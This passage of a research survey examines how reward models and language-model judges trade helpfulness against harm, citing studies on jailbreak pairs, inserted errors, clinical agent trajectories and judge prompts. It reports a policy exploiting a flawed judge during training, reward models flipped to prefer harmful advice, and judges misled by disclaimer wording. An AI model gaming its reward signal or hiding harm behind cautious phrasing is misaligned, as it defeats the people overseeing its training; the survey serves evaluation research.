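| Refusal | 0% | 67% | 0.33 |

The thin answer's Borda count is always 0.67, while the full but dangerous answer's equals the share of labels that concern helpfulness. The thin answer therefore ranks first when half the labels concern helpfulness, but the dangerous answer ranks first once that share exceeds two-thirds. The size of the overdose doesn't affect the ranking, because the labels don't record it.

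Averaging the actual values would give a different result. If the four replies are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for helpfulness and the wrong dose is worth −100 points for harmlessness, the dangerous reply comes first only when more than 99% of the labels concern helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

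Training on numerical ratings can recover how severe a flaw is. Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer2 reward models with least-squares regression, which learns the average rating by minimizing the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. But a scale from 0 to 4 has a floor, so annotators can't record that one flaw is a hundred times worse than another. There is also an argument for giving extreme values less weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a few people with extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

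The researchers tested the effect of pooling on Anthropic's data. They trained three reward models and gave them pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content).

| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Correct choice of the more helpful response to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
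| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling preserved most of the reward model's ability to judge helpfulness, but the model still preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time. The researchers attribute this to helpfulness, because the harmful replies answered the request while the safe ones refused. These replies differ somewhat from mixed responses like the fever answer, because the request itself was harmful and almost any full reply would be too.

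They propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A reply that looks excellent for helpfulness and terrible for harmlessness gets a wide range. Ranking replies by the first percentile of their range then works somewhat like taking the minimum. With one version of the method, this cut the share of harmful replies that scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method doesn't require knowing which question each annotator answered. But it penalizes disagreement of any kind, so it could also lower the score of a harmless response that people disagree about.

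### What regressions and probes can measure

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained partly on Anthropic's pooled data. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score.

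All else being equal, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this implies that the harmless text would win 89% of the time. Eloquence added 0.81 points. In an earlier version of the reward model, trained without Anthropic's data, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points and eloquence raised it by 1.40. Training on the pooled labels therefore seems to have made the model reward harmlessness, although the labels mixed answers to two different questions.

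The reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs, even though it was trained on them. Some of those labels may have been wrong or nearly arbitrary, so the 26% is not a reliable measure of how often the reward model undervalued harm. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time when both versions of the reward model disagreed with it, compared with 86% when both versions agreed with it.

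The regression can't show whether the reward model averages or applies a veto, because it adds up one coefficient per feature and so assumes that strengths can offset harms. The invented scores below come from two reward models, one that gives every harmful response zero and one that adds points for each feature.

| Response | Model with a veto | Model with a sum |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and eloquent | 4 | 3.5 |
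| Harmless and plain | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful and eloquent | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful and plain | 0 | −0.5 |

With equal numbers of each type of response, the regression gives the same coefficients for both models, 3 points for harmlessness and 1 for eloquence. Researchers would need to add an interaction term to tell the models apart. It measures how much more eloquence adds to the score of a harmless response than to that of a harmful one, and would be 2 for the veto and 0 for the sum. Revel and colleagues' equation has no interaction terms. Their yes-or-no labels also don't distinguish a response that is harmful throughout from a good one with a single harmful part.

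A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a reward model's internal state, leaving the reward model unchanged, to test whether that state encodes a given quality. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed many reward models for harmlessness and for the HelpSteer qualities. For GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the probe separated harmful from harmless responses with 91% accuracy, but sorted responses into incorrect, partially correct and correct with only 52% accuracy. For some other reward models, accuracy on the three-way sorting was below 50%.

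Huo and colleagues describe their middle category as accurate responses with some false information, but they filled it with responses rated 3, the *HelpSteer* rating that rules out misleading information. The responses that do mix accurate and false information are rated 2 and are in the incorrect category, so this result doesn't show that reward models barely register partial correctness. The original dataset also had only one annotator per response, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

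### When the penalty falls on the wrong thing

A harm penalty can also lower the scores of responses that aren't harmful. A writer often has to state the stereotype behind a hateful post to explain why it is hateful. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had four language models write three versions of explanations for about 31,000 social media posts. The models were given only the post for the first version. For the second, they were also told whether people had found the post offensive, and for the third, they were given human notes on the target group and the stereotype.

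In a check of 200 examples, people preferred the third version to the second for 59% of the offensive posts. Two general-purpose reward models, ArmoRM and URM, scored it higher in only 28% and 23% of pairs, respectively. Their scores tended to rise when automatic detectors rated the language as inoffensive and to fall when the sentiment was more negative. The models seem to have penalized offensive ideas even in explanations that exposed those ideas.

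A veto triggered by such wording would reject the most informative explanations. The study didn't test for a strict veto, and some of its results look more like a large deduction. ArmoRM scored the stereotype-informed explanation higher than the version written from the post alone 49% of the time, and URM did so 44% of the time. The extra context may have made up for part of the penalty.

Vecchi and colleagues then changed how ArmoRM combines its separate scores for qualities such as coherence and truthfulness into one number. The adjusted model preferred the third version to the second in 79% of pairs, so the separate scores must have contained much of the information needed to favor the richer explanations. But the adjustment may go too far, because the researchers trained it to prefer the third version for every offensive post, and people's preference for that version was much weaker.

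Further training can also quickly change how much weight a reward model gives to harm. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested two strong open reward models on 799 pairs of replies, one with sound advice and one with harmful advice, on subjects from medicine to home repairs. The replies in each pair were similar in length and amount of hedging. Before further training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful reply higher, and it scored the sound one 37 points higher on average.

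The researchers then trained this model on 1,000 pairs whose labels favored the harmful advice. It preferred harmful advice in 88% of the test pairs after training on medical pairs and in 98% after training on financial pairs. The change extended well beyond the subject of the training data. Yet the model's overall score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell by only about five points, so a developer who looked only at that score could miss the reversal.

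A control experiment is more relevant to ordinary development. Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 pairs in which both replies gave sound medical advice and the more polite one was labeled as better. Afterward, sound advice outscored harmful advice by an average of 3 points, down from 37. The model now preferred the harmful reply in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones. Part of the drop in the lead came from a narrower range of scores overall, so a one-point lead meant more after training than before. But the model also became worse at ranking sound advice above harmful advice, as its new mistakes show.

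None of these pairs tests a mixed response directly, because the harmful reply had no large advantage in quality. A 37-point lead might be enough to keep a thin, safe answer above a thorough, dangerous one, but the experiment didn't measure how many points thoroughness adds.

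## Reward models tested on good responses with an inserted error

Researchers can test directly what a reward model has learned about flaws by adding an error to a good response and checking whether the score falls. Human labels don't show this, although they limit what the model can learn.

### False and harmful passages in long responses

Huang and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to the fever example. Google's Gemini 2.5 answered 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (very roughly 750 to 6,000 words). Each test pair has two copies of an answer that differ in one passage, which is false or harmful in one copy and similar but sound in the other. GPT-4o wrote the false passages to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful ones were stock phrases based on common safety problems. A reward model got a pair right if it ranked the sound copy higher. The researchers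 left out mathematical problems because an error in the middle of a solution would disrupt the steps after it.

The tests covered two models from 2024, GPT-4o as a judge and the classifier Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as length increased. It also missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end, a weakness language models share when they look for facts in long documents.

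The classifier's accuracy depended much less on length, but it caught errors near the end of a response more often than earlier ones. The researchers suggest this is because its training pairs often differ mainly in their later parts. Another possible reason is that classifiers usually compute the score at the last token, where recent text may have the most influence. A reward model with this bias might penalize a wrong dose in the closing summary but miss the same dose in the second paragraph.

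Huang and colleagues scaled the number of insertions with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, so an 8,000-token copy contains eight errors. The classifier's steady accuracy therefore doesn't show that a single error lowers the score as much in a long response as in a short one. The judge from the earlier example gives each sound sentence +1 and each dangerous sentence −5 and averages them. If 1,000 tokens hold 50 sentences, one error in 50 sentences lowers the average by 0.12, and so do eight errors in 400. A single error in 400 sentences lowers it by only 0.015.

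Each copy may in fact have contained only one error, because that would explain the number of pairs. If every insertion produced its own pair, there would be 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 3,600 pairs for each of the two types of error, which matches the paper's total of 7,200. Even then, the test would reveal little about dilution, because it records only which copy scored higher. A classifier whose penalty shrank from 0.12 to 0.015 would still rank both pairs correctly, but the smaller penalty would hardly help a short, correct answer outscore a long one with an error.

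Judges are also less accurate when they score responses one at a time. In the benchmark's main comparisons, which use complete responses without inserted errors, GPT-4o found the best response 60.9% of the time when it saw the candidates together and 41.1% when it scored each one separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. The judges often gave a good response and a worse one the same score, which the benchmark counts as a failure. A judge may therefore be able to tell two responses apart and still give both the same reward, so an error too small to lower the score by one step on the judge's scale has no effect on training.

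### Plain right answers against polished wrong ones

Even if a reward model passes an insertion test, the strengths of a response can still outweigh an error when the model scores it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this. The benchmark pairs right and wrong responses and varies their style separately from their content.

For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then introduced an error into it, guided by a prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. People checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained a mistake. For math and programming, one right and one wrong answer were chosen from many GPT-4o samples, so GPT-4o made those errors without being told to. The safety part has two kinds of prompt. For harmful requests, the right response is a refusal and the wrong one is a harmful reply from an uncensored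 model. For harmless requests that sound alarming, the right response is an answer and the wrong one is a refusal.

GPT-4o then wrote each response in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons at three levels of difficulty.

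| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong response always has the more elaborate style. For general questions, a correct answer of about 40 tokens can be paired with a wrong one of nearly 500.

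Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked only 46.6% of the hard pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. It did even worse on hard pairs in math (28.4%) and programming (30.7%). Across all three difficulty levels, it scored 95.7% on safety and 54.5% on programming, so it was much better at recognizing an entirely inappropriate response than at finding a bug.

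More recent training has not removed the problem by default. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public set of preference pairs, and it got 42.4% of the hard comparisons right. They then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, and retrained it with weights chosen to trade accuracy on easy comparisons for accuracy on hard ones.

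| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The reweighted model gained 14 points on the hard pairs and lost 14 on the easy ones, while its normal score fell slightly. Style had less influence on its scores, but the model was no better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones when the styles matched. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, which they had not used to choose the weights, overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

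SOLAR did better on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, so it seems to favor plainer responses. Because that bias helps when the wrong answer is elaborate and hurts when the right one is, a high score on the hard pairs isn't always a sign of better judgment.

The training data help explain the more common bias. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this modest tendency into a strong link between length and score. Selecting data carefully can weaken this link. Wang and colleagues describe one series of reward models as the state of the art in resisting the influence of length and formatting. Its developers chose 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million.

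Newer judges also have higher overall averages. Chen and colleagues' judge, which sorts differences into material and immaterial, averages 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o in the same table. It scores 92.4% on safety, 73.1% on general questions and 63.2% on programming. But an overall average combines the easy, normal and hard comparisons. A model that scored 70% on all three would have about the same average as the 2024 Skywork model, which scored 89% on easy, 75% on normal and 47% on hard comparisons.

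Scoring qualities separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. NVIDIA's Nemotron model gives a response one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Liu and colleagues found that the correctness scores of right and wrong responses were clearly separated only in the safety part, and overlapped heavily in math and programming. Requiring a minimum correctness score would let through many wrong answers and reject many right ones.

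Unlike the response in the fever example, the harmful replies in RM-Bench's safety part are harmful throughout, and a math solution with the wrong final answer has failed at its main task. The general questions come closest to testing mixed responses, but a wrong response there may have the advantage of useful extra detail or only of bold type and headings. The hard score therefore measures how much either detail or formatting can make up for an error. The benchmark also doesn't grade errors by severity, so a wrong term in a physics answer counts the same as dangerous advice would.

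### Errors made on purpose and errors made by accident

Researchers usually create the errors for an insertion test by prompting a language model to write them. These errors may differ from the ones models make by accident. Malik and colleagues compared the two kinds while building the factuality part of RewardBench 2.

The researchers collected ordinary answers from nine language models and more from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Each test item has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate answer in each item, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o.

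Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers contained natural errors. Using only such errors would have left too few items, so the final test combines 213 items with natural errors and 269 with induced ones. Even on this easier mixture, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led the overall ranking in 2025 scored 84.6% for factuality and 96.7% for safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5% for factuality.

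An induced error may clash with the text around it or be something that a model would rarely write unprompted. For example, one of the wrong answers about cricket includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. A natural error is text that a language model produced because it was fairly probable, and a reward model built from a similar language model may make the same mistake. The two language models that labeled the answers for accuracy may also have mislabeled natural errors more often, which could explain part of the difference.

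If the difference is real, insertion tests overstate how many errors reward models catch in ordinary use. The 75 ml dose could be especially hard to catch because the only error is a missing decimal point. This limitation of insertion tests applies to Huang and colleagues' false passages and to the general questions in RM-Bench, but not to RM-Bench's math and programming answers.

RewardBench 2 also largely leaves open how much a flaw should lower a response's score. One part tests whether responses follow precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Malik and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious whether a poor response that follows the instruction is better than an excellent one that breaks it. They therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model to keep their quality similar, and removed the instructions that lowered quality the most. These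 choices make the labels easier to defend, but they remove comparisons that would help show whether a reward model averages a response's strengths and flaws or treats a single flaw as a veto. The test was still difficult, with two-thirds of the 21 leading reward models scoring below 50%.

Another part, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones. A veto on errors would produce this pattern, but so could compensatory scoring, because the answers are so short that a wrong one has no other merits to offset the error.

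Scores on such benchmarks predict how well reward models work in best-of-n sampling better than how well they work in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-n performance, and the factuality score had the strongest correlation of any part. Malik and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a language model that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models from the same model family, trained on similar prompts, raised it to about 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 69. A reward model from another family scored 73 on the benchmark but raised the language model's average to only 54.5.

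The same problem affects judges. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily during training with both judges, but the quality of the language model trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A judge that picks the right response for the wrong reason can score well on a fixed set of pairs and still be easy for a language model to exploit during training.

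### Edits that make a safe reply worse

Other researchers start with a safe response and add something bad. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o edit responses along 15 qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and appropriate language. For each quality, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words and then used them to rewrite the response. The researchers checked how each edit changed the score and whether it reversed the reward model's preference between two responses.

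One of their examples is a question about betting on dog fights. Three reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and two with 8 billion parameters, all preferred a reply that avoided the question. When GPT-4o added detailed harmful content to that reply, both larger models lowered its score, so they could detect the harm. But one of them, the Skywork model that Huang and colleagues later tested, raised the score when the edited reply offered to help with the harmful activity. An offer to help usually improves a response, and the model seems to have rewarded it here without taking enough account of the request.

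Surprisingly, the less preferred reply scored higher in all three models after details on how to identify winning dogs were added. A strict veto on harm would have kept it at the lowest score regardless of the addition. Either the models didn't treat the original reply as harmful enough to trigger a veto, or the extra information still counted in its favor. A single example isn't enough to tell which, but it shows that the effect of harmful detail can depend on the rest of the reply.

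To test one surprising result more widely, the researchers inserted "the hell" into 110 evasive replies, as in "What the hell do you mean?" The small OpenAssistant model preferred the ruder version 56% of the time, while the two larger models preferred it 30% and 15% of the time. A short insult is easy to notice, and the edit added nothing useful, so these models either failed to penalize the rudeness or rewarded it.

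Individual edits are weak evidence about causes, because rewriting a response to be more harmful can also change its length, tone or clarity. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations with two kinds of edits. If a behavior explains why one response outscored another, adding it to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. Explanations from Jiang and colleagues' method passed both tests only 19% to 23% of the time, depending on the reward model. A language model trained on the results of such edits to write better explanations had a pass rate of 48% at best. The dog-fighting example therefore shows how scores changed after certain rewrites, but not necessarily that the named quality caused the change.

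### Which flaws the models missed and which they outweighed

One example from Liu and colleagues separates the two problems. The question is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct one-sentence answer 4.48 points. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to that wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The error lowered the score by 0.01 points, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19. The wrong answer scored higher mainly because the model barely penalized the error, so a very small advantage was enough.

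Failures in Huang and colleagues' test are also missed flaws. The same is probably true of most failures on RM-Bench's normal pairs, where the styles match. A judge that gives both copies the same score may have detected the flaw without lowering the score.

The hard pairs combine both problems, but comparing them with the normal pairs gives a rough estimate of each. The 2024 Skywork model got 25% of the normal pairs wrong and 53% of the hard ones. Even if it failed every hard pair whose flaw it had missed when the styles matched, that would leave about 28% of the hard pairs, or roughly half of its hard failures, in which style outweighed an error the model could detect. For the reweighted Gemma model, the same calculation leaves about 12% of the hard pairs, or less than a third of its hard failures. These figures are approximate because the normal and hard comparisons don't pair the styles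 in the same proportions.

Failures on the factuality part of RewardBench 2 can't be divided this way. The right and wrong answers may differ in detail and style as well as accuracy, and the accuracy figure measures only how often the right answer ranked first. Overall averages on RM-Bench have the same limitation. In the dog-fighting example, the falling scores show that the larger models detected the added harm, but the higher score for an offer to help could mean either that Skywork failed to detect the harm or that it gave more weight to helpfulness.

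For each question, RM-Bench includes a detailed correct response, a detailed incorrect one and a concise correct one, which are the three needed to separate the two problems on that question. But Liu and colleagues report average accuracy instead of how often reward models rank the three responses in each possible order. Counting those rankings would separate the problems directly, and repeating the count with minor and dangerous errors would show whether reward models penalize more harmful errors more heavily.

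## Language model judges tested on mostly correct work

A judge's written explanation sometimes shows whether it missed an error or identified the error but did not penalize it. Researchers can also vary whether a judge receives relevant records to check claims against or has only the response and its own knowledge.

### Errors in clinical agents' work

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested judges on the work of clinical agents, language models that search patients' electronic records and place orders for drugs, tests and referrals. A trajectory is the log of one task: the agent's reasoning, its requests and orders, the record system's responses and the final answer.

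Ghafouri started with 193 trajectories that had passed both a benchmark's grader and a stricter checker based on fixed rules. Agents had produced 137 of them and scripts the other 56. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error each. Six open-weight judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, assessed the correct and faulty versions separately.

The main measure, discrimination, is the share of faulty trajectories a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The results below are averages for judges instructed to examine each step.

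| What the judge saw | Correct trajectories flagged | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's requests and orders | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the record system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

With a more general instruction, judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of correct trajectories. They flagged faulty ones about equally often, so their flags did not distinguish faulty trajectories from correct ones. About three-quarters of the errors left the final answer unchanged, and no judge could have detected those from the answer alone. But the judges did no better when the error changed the answer. For example, if an agent misreports a patient's potassium level, a judge cannot check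 the value without the patient's record.

With the whole trajectory, overall discrimination reached 0.75. Including the agent's reasoning didn't help, and it lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because a wrong number looks better supported when the reasoning repeats it.

Detection also varied by type of error, even when judges had the whole trajectory.

| Error | Faulty copies | Caught by the average judge | Caught by a majority of the six judges | Caught by the rule-based checker |
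|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
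| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

Tenfold dose errors, like the one in the fever example, were among the easier errors to catch. Five of the judges caught all nine overdoses. The other, MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 adapted for medicine, missed four. The ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size missed none, so medical training doesn't guarantee a better judge, although nine cases are too few for a precise comparison.

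Misreported values were much harder for the judge. In an exploratory review of 40 "safe" verdicts, Ghafouri found nine whose explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. In those cases the judge had detected the error but didn't fail the trajectory for it.

### Combining judges with fixed rules

Combining the six judges raised discrimination only from 0.81, the best single judge's score, to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. The rule-based checker misses different errors. For example, it never checks whether a code refers to the right drug, but it always flags a missing lab check. Together, the checker and the judges detected 97% of errors, where an error counted as detected if either the checker or a majority of judges flagged it.

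The table shows that the checker caught every error of five types, and that the majority caught every wrong unit and wrong code. The remaining 3%, about 12 errors, must therefore all be misreported values, so both missed roughly one in five of those.

The 97% doesn't measure false alarms, because all the correct trajectories had passed the checker before they entered the test, so it couldn't wrongly flag any of them. The individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of correct trajectories. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of trajectories contained an error, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, compared with 63% if 5% of trajectories contained one. A veto based on such a judge would therefore mostly penalize correct work when errors are rare.

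The test also doesn't show whether judges are stricter about more dangerous errors. Discrimination was 0.16 higher for errors in the most harmful category, but most of those were wrong doses, which the judges detected well anyway. The harm levels came from fixed rules, not from clinicians. Other medical research offers little evidence on this question. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies that used language models as judges in healthcare. Of these, 36 had no reported tests for bias, and none included a test of whether the judge graded severity correctly.

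### When one impression colors every rating

Raters often let their overall impression influence their ratings of separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. This can let a response pass a rubric's gate, even though the gate is meant to stop strengths in other qualities from making up for a failure in one. Suppose the full fever answer deserves 0.3 for accuracy because of its 75 ml dose, and the gate requires 0.5. If the answer's clear writing and sound advice lead the judge to rate its accuracy at 0.55, the answer passes.

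*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in 12 judges that graded 977 Portuguese student essays on five skills. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so ratings can correlate without a halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each skill's difficulty, then correlated the parts of the ratings that the model didn't explain. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

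Trained human graders show halo too. When language model judges rated two sets of English essays on the same qualities as human graders, the judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human graders scored 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved, because the human graders' figures were much lower, from 0.00 to 0.26, when the statistical model was fitted to their ratings alone. The study used ordinary essays, so it shows that ratings of different qualities rise and fall together, but not how often good writing leads a judge to miss a dangerous error.

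The judges differed even more in severity, which matters for any gate with a fixed threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, two judges' average scores for the same essays differed by 219 points, although all 12 judges had similar correlations with human scores. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human scores as correct. Adjusting its scores with 100 human-graded essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%.

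Model updates can also shift the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer who upgraded from 4.5 to 4.6 and kept the same threshold would have unintentionally made the gate much stricter.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

Grading each skill separately is a partial remedy for halo. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rate each of the five skills in its own request instead of all five together. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This suggests that a gated criterion, such as a correct dose, should have its own request, separate from tone and completeness.

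Grading each criterion in a separate request doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared this method with showing the judge the whole rubric at once. Three language model judges graded 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, using samples from seven benchmarks with human ratings. The texts included chatbot replies, student essays and chemistry answers. Under both methods, the judges gave one verdict per criterion.

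The study's main conclusions held for both methods. Wherever the criteria had graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. The researchers also looked at 84 verdicts on which Jev, a fast model that returns only probabilities, was confidently wrong. The language model judges repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time with separate criteria and 96.8% with whole rubrics. They would have repeated it about half the time if their errors had been independent.

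Some of these shared errors may have occurred because the judges' instructions left out conventions that the human raters knew. Asking about one criterion at a time didn't remove the shared errors. Missing knowledge is a separate problem from halo, and a narrower question won't supply a fact the judge lacks, such as the safe dose of paracetamol.

Separate grading cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric grading for two of the judges and 1.2 times as much for the third, even though it multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria. These results concern agreement with human ratings, not the effects of training a language model on the scores.

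### Wording that misleads harm judges

Judges can also mistake how a response sounds for what it contains. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs harmful requests with several harmful and harmless replies each. It counts a reply as harmful if any part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. This definition works like a veto, because one such part makes the whole reply harmful however many warnings surround it.

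Some of the harmless replies were empty affirmations, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide with no guide after it. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the replies using four published prompts. One, from JailbreakBench, tells the judge to classify an affirmation without harmful content as safe. GPT-4o still gave the empty affirmations an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. For a request about stealing a neighbor's puppy, it scored the empty promise at 1 and a reply that described actual methods at 0.667.

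The opposite mistake, underrating harm, is more dangerous in a mixed response. Under another judge prompt, which scores harm from 1 to 5, harmful replies that began with a refusal and then complied averaged 4.0, while replies that merely repeated the request averaged 4.7. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, gave an average of only 0.082 out of 1 to replies that presented harmful content as examples of what not to do. The cautious wording seems to have offset much of the harm in the scores, although a reader could ignore it.

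Clearer instructions help with some of these cases. The StrongReject prompt includes a rule that disclaimers and warnings should not affect the score. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored the replies that refused and then complied above irrelevant ones. It was the most effective of the four prompts overall, with 0.75 out of 1 on the benchmark. But the JailbreakBench result shows that a judge can fail to follow an explicit rule. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may follow such rules more reliably.

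ROUGE, a much simpler method, did better, reaching 0.823. Here it counts how many words of a reference text also appear in the reply. It had an advantage because the reference text was an example of a harmful answer to the same request. As in the clinical test, having something to compare the reply with may matter more than how sophisticated the judge is.

### Vetoes written into a judge's instructions

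A developer can also ask the judge itself to apply a veto. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write reusable judging instructions from 100 example comparisons in each subject area. Their method generates several versions of the instructions and keeps the one that works best on the examples.

Under the instructions it produced for factual questions, any invented detail or major factual error makes a response "automatically inferior" to one without such flaws, regardless of style or length. In the example, a short answer that chocolate's main ingredient is cocoa beans ranks above a long essay that adds coconut oil. Minor imprecision is acceptable only if no better response exists. A judge that followed these rules would prefer the thin fever answer to the one with the 75 ml dose, provided it recognized the dose as wrong.

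With the full instructions, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B on the factuality part of RewardBench 2 rose from 52.2% to 64.3%. This gain can't be attributed to the veto alone, because the instructions also contain a step-by-step procedure and several other principles. The benchmark also favors such a rule, since the accurate response is always the correct choice. It doesn't test whether a detailed history essay with one wrong date should lose to an error-free paragraph that says little.

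The instructions helped much less on pairs of health answers, where Qwen3-8B improved only from 53.5% to 54.3%, barely better than guessing. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the medical knowledge the task requires and to the similarity of the answers, which came from the same model.

A general veto has one advantage over a rubric written for each question, which is that it can cover errors the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubrics before judging, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. In 34% of the failures that the researchers analyzed, the rubric lacked a necessary criterion. For example, a rule against invented details covers the coconut oil, which a rubric based on the question alone is unlikely to mention.

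Developers can instead apply the veto themselves, using the judge's scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) has five language models rate each medical answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, with a separate request for every rating. It classifies an answer as "Critical" if the median rating for any kind of harm is 0.4 or more. An answer with a median of 0.9 for false or misleading information and 0 for everything else is therefore Critical. The paper also reports a weighted sum, which would be only 0.225 for this answer because false or misleading information has a weight of 0.25.

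The system flagged 13.4% of answers to questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA and 2.9% of those from PubMedQA, which is based on research papers. Because it uses medians, one or two unusually harsh or lenient models can't decide the verdict on their own. But if three of the five overlook a wrong dose, the veto fails. Ghafouri and Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors, which make this failure more likely than it would be with independent judges.

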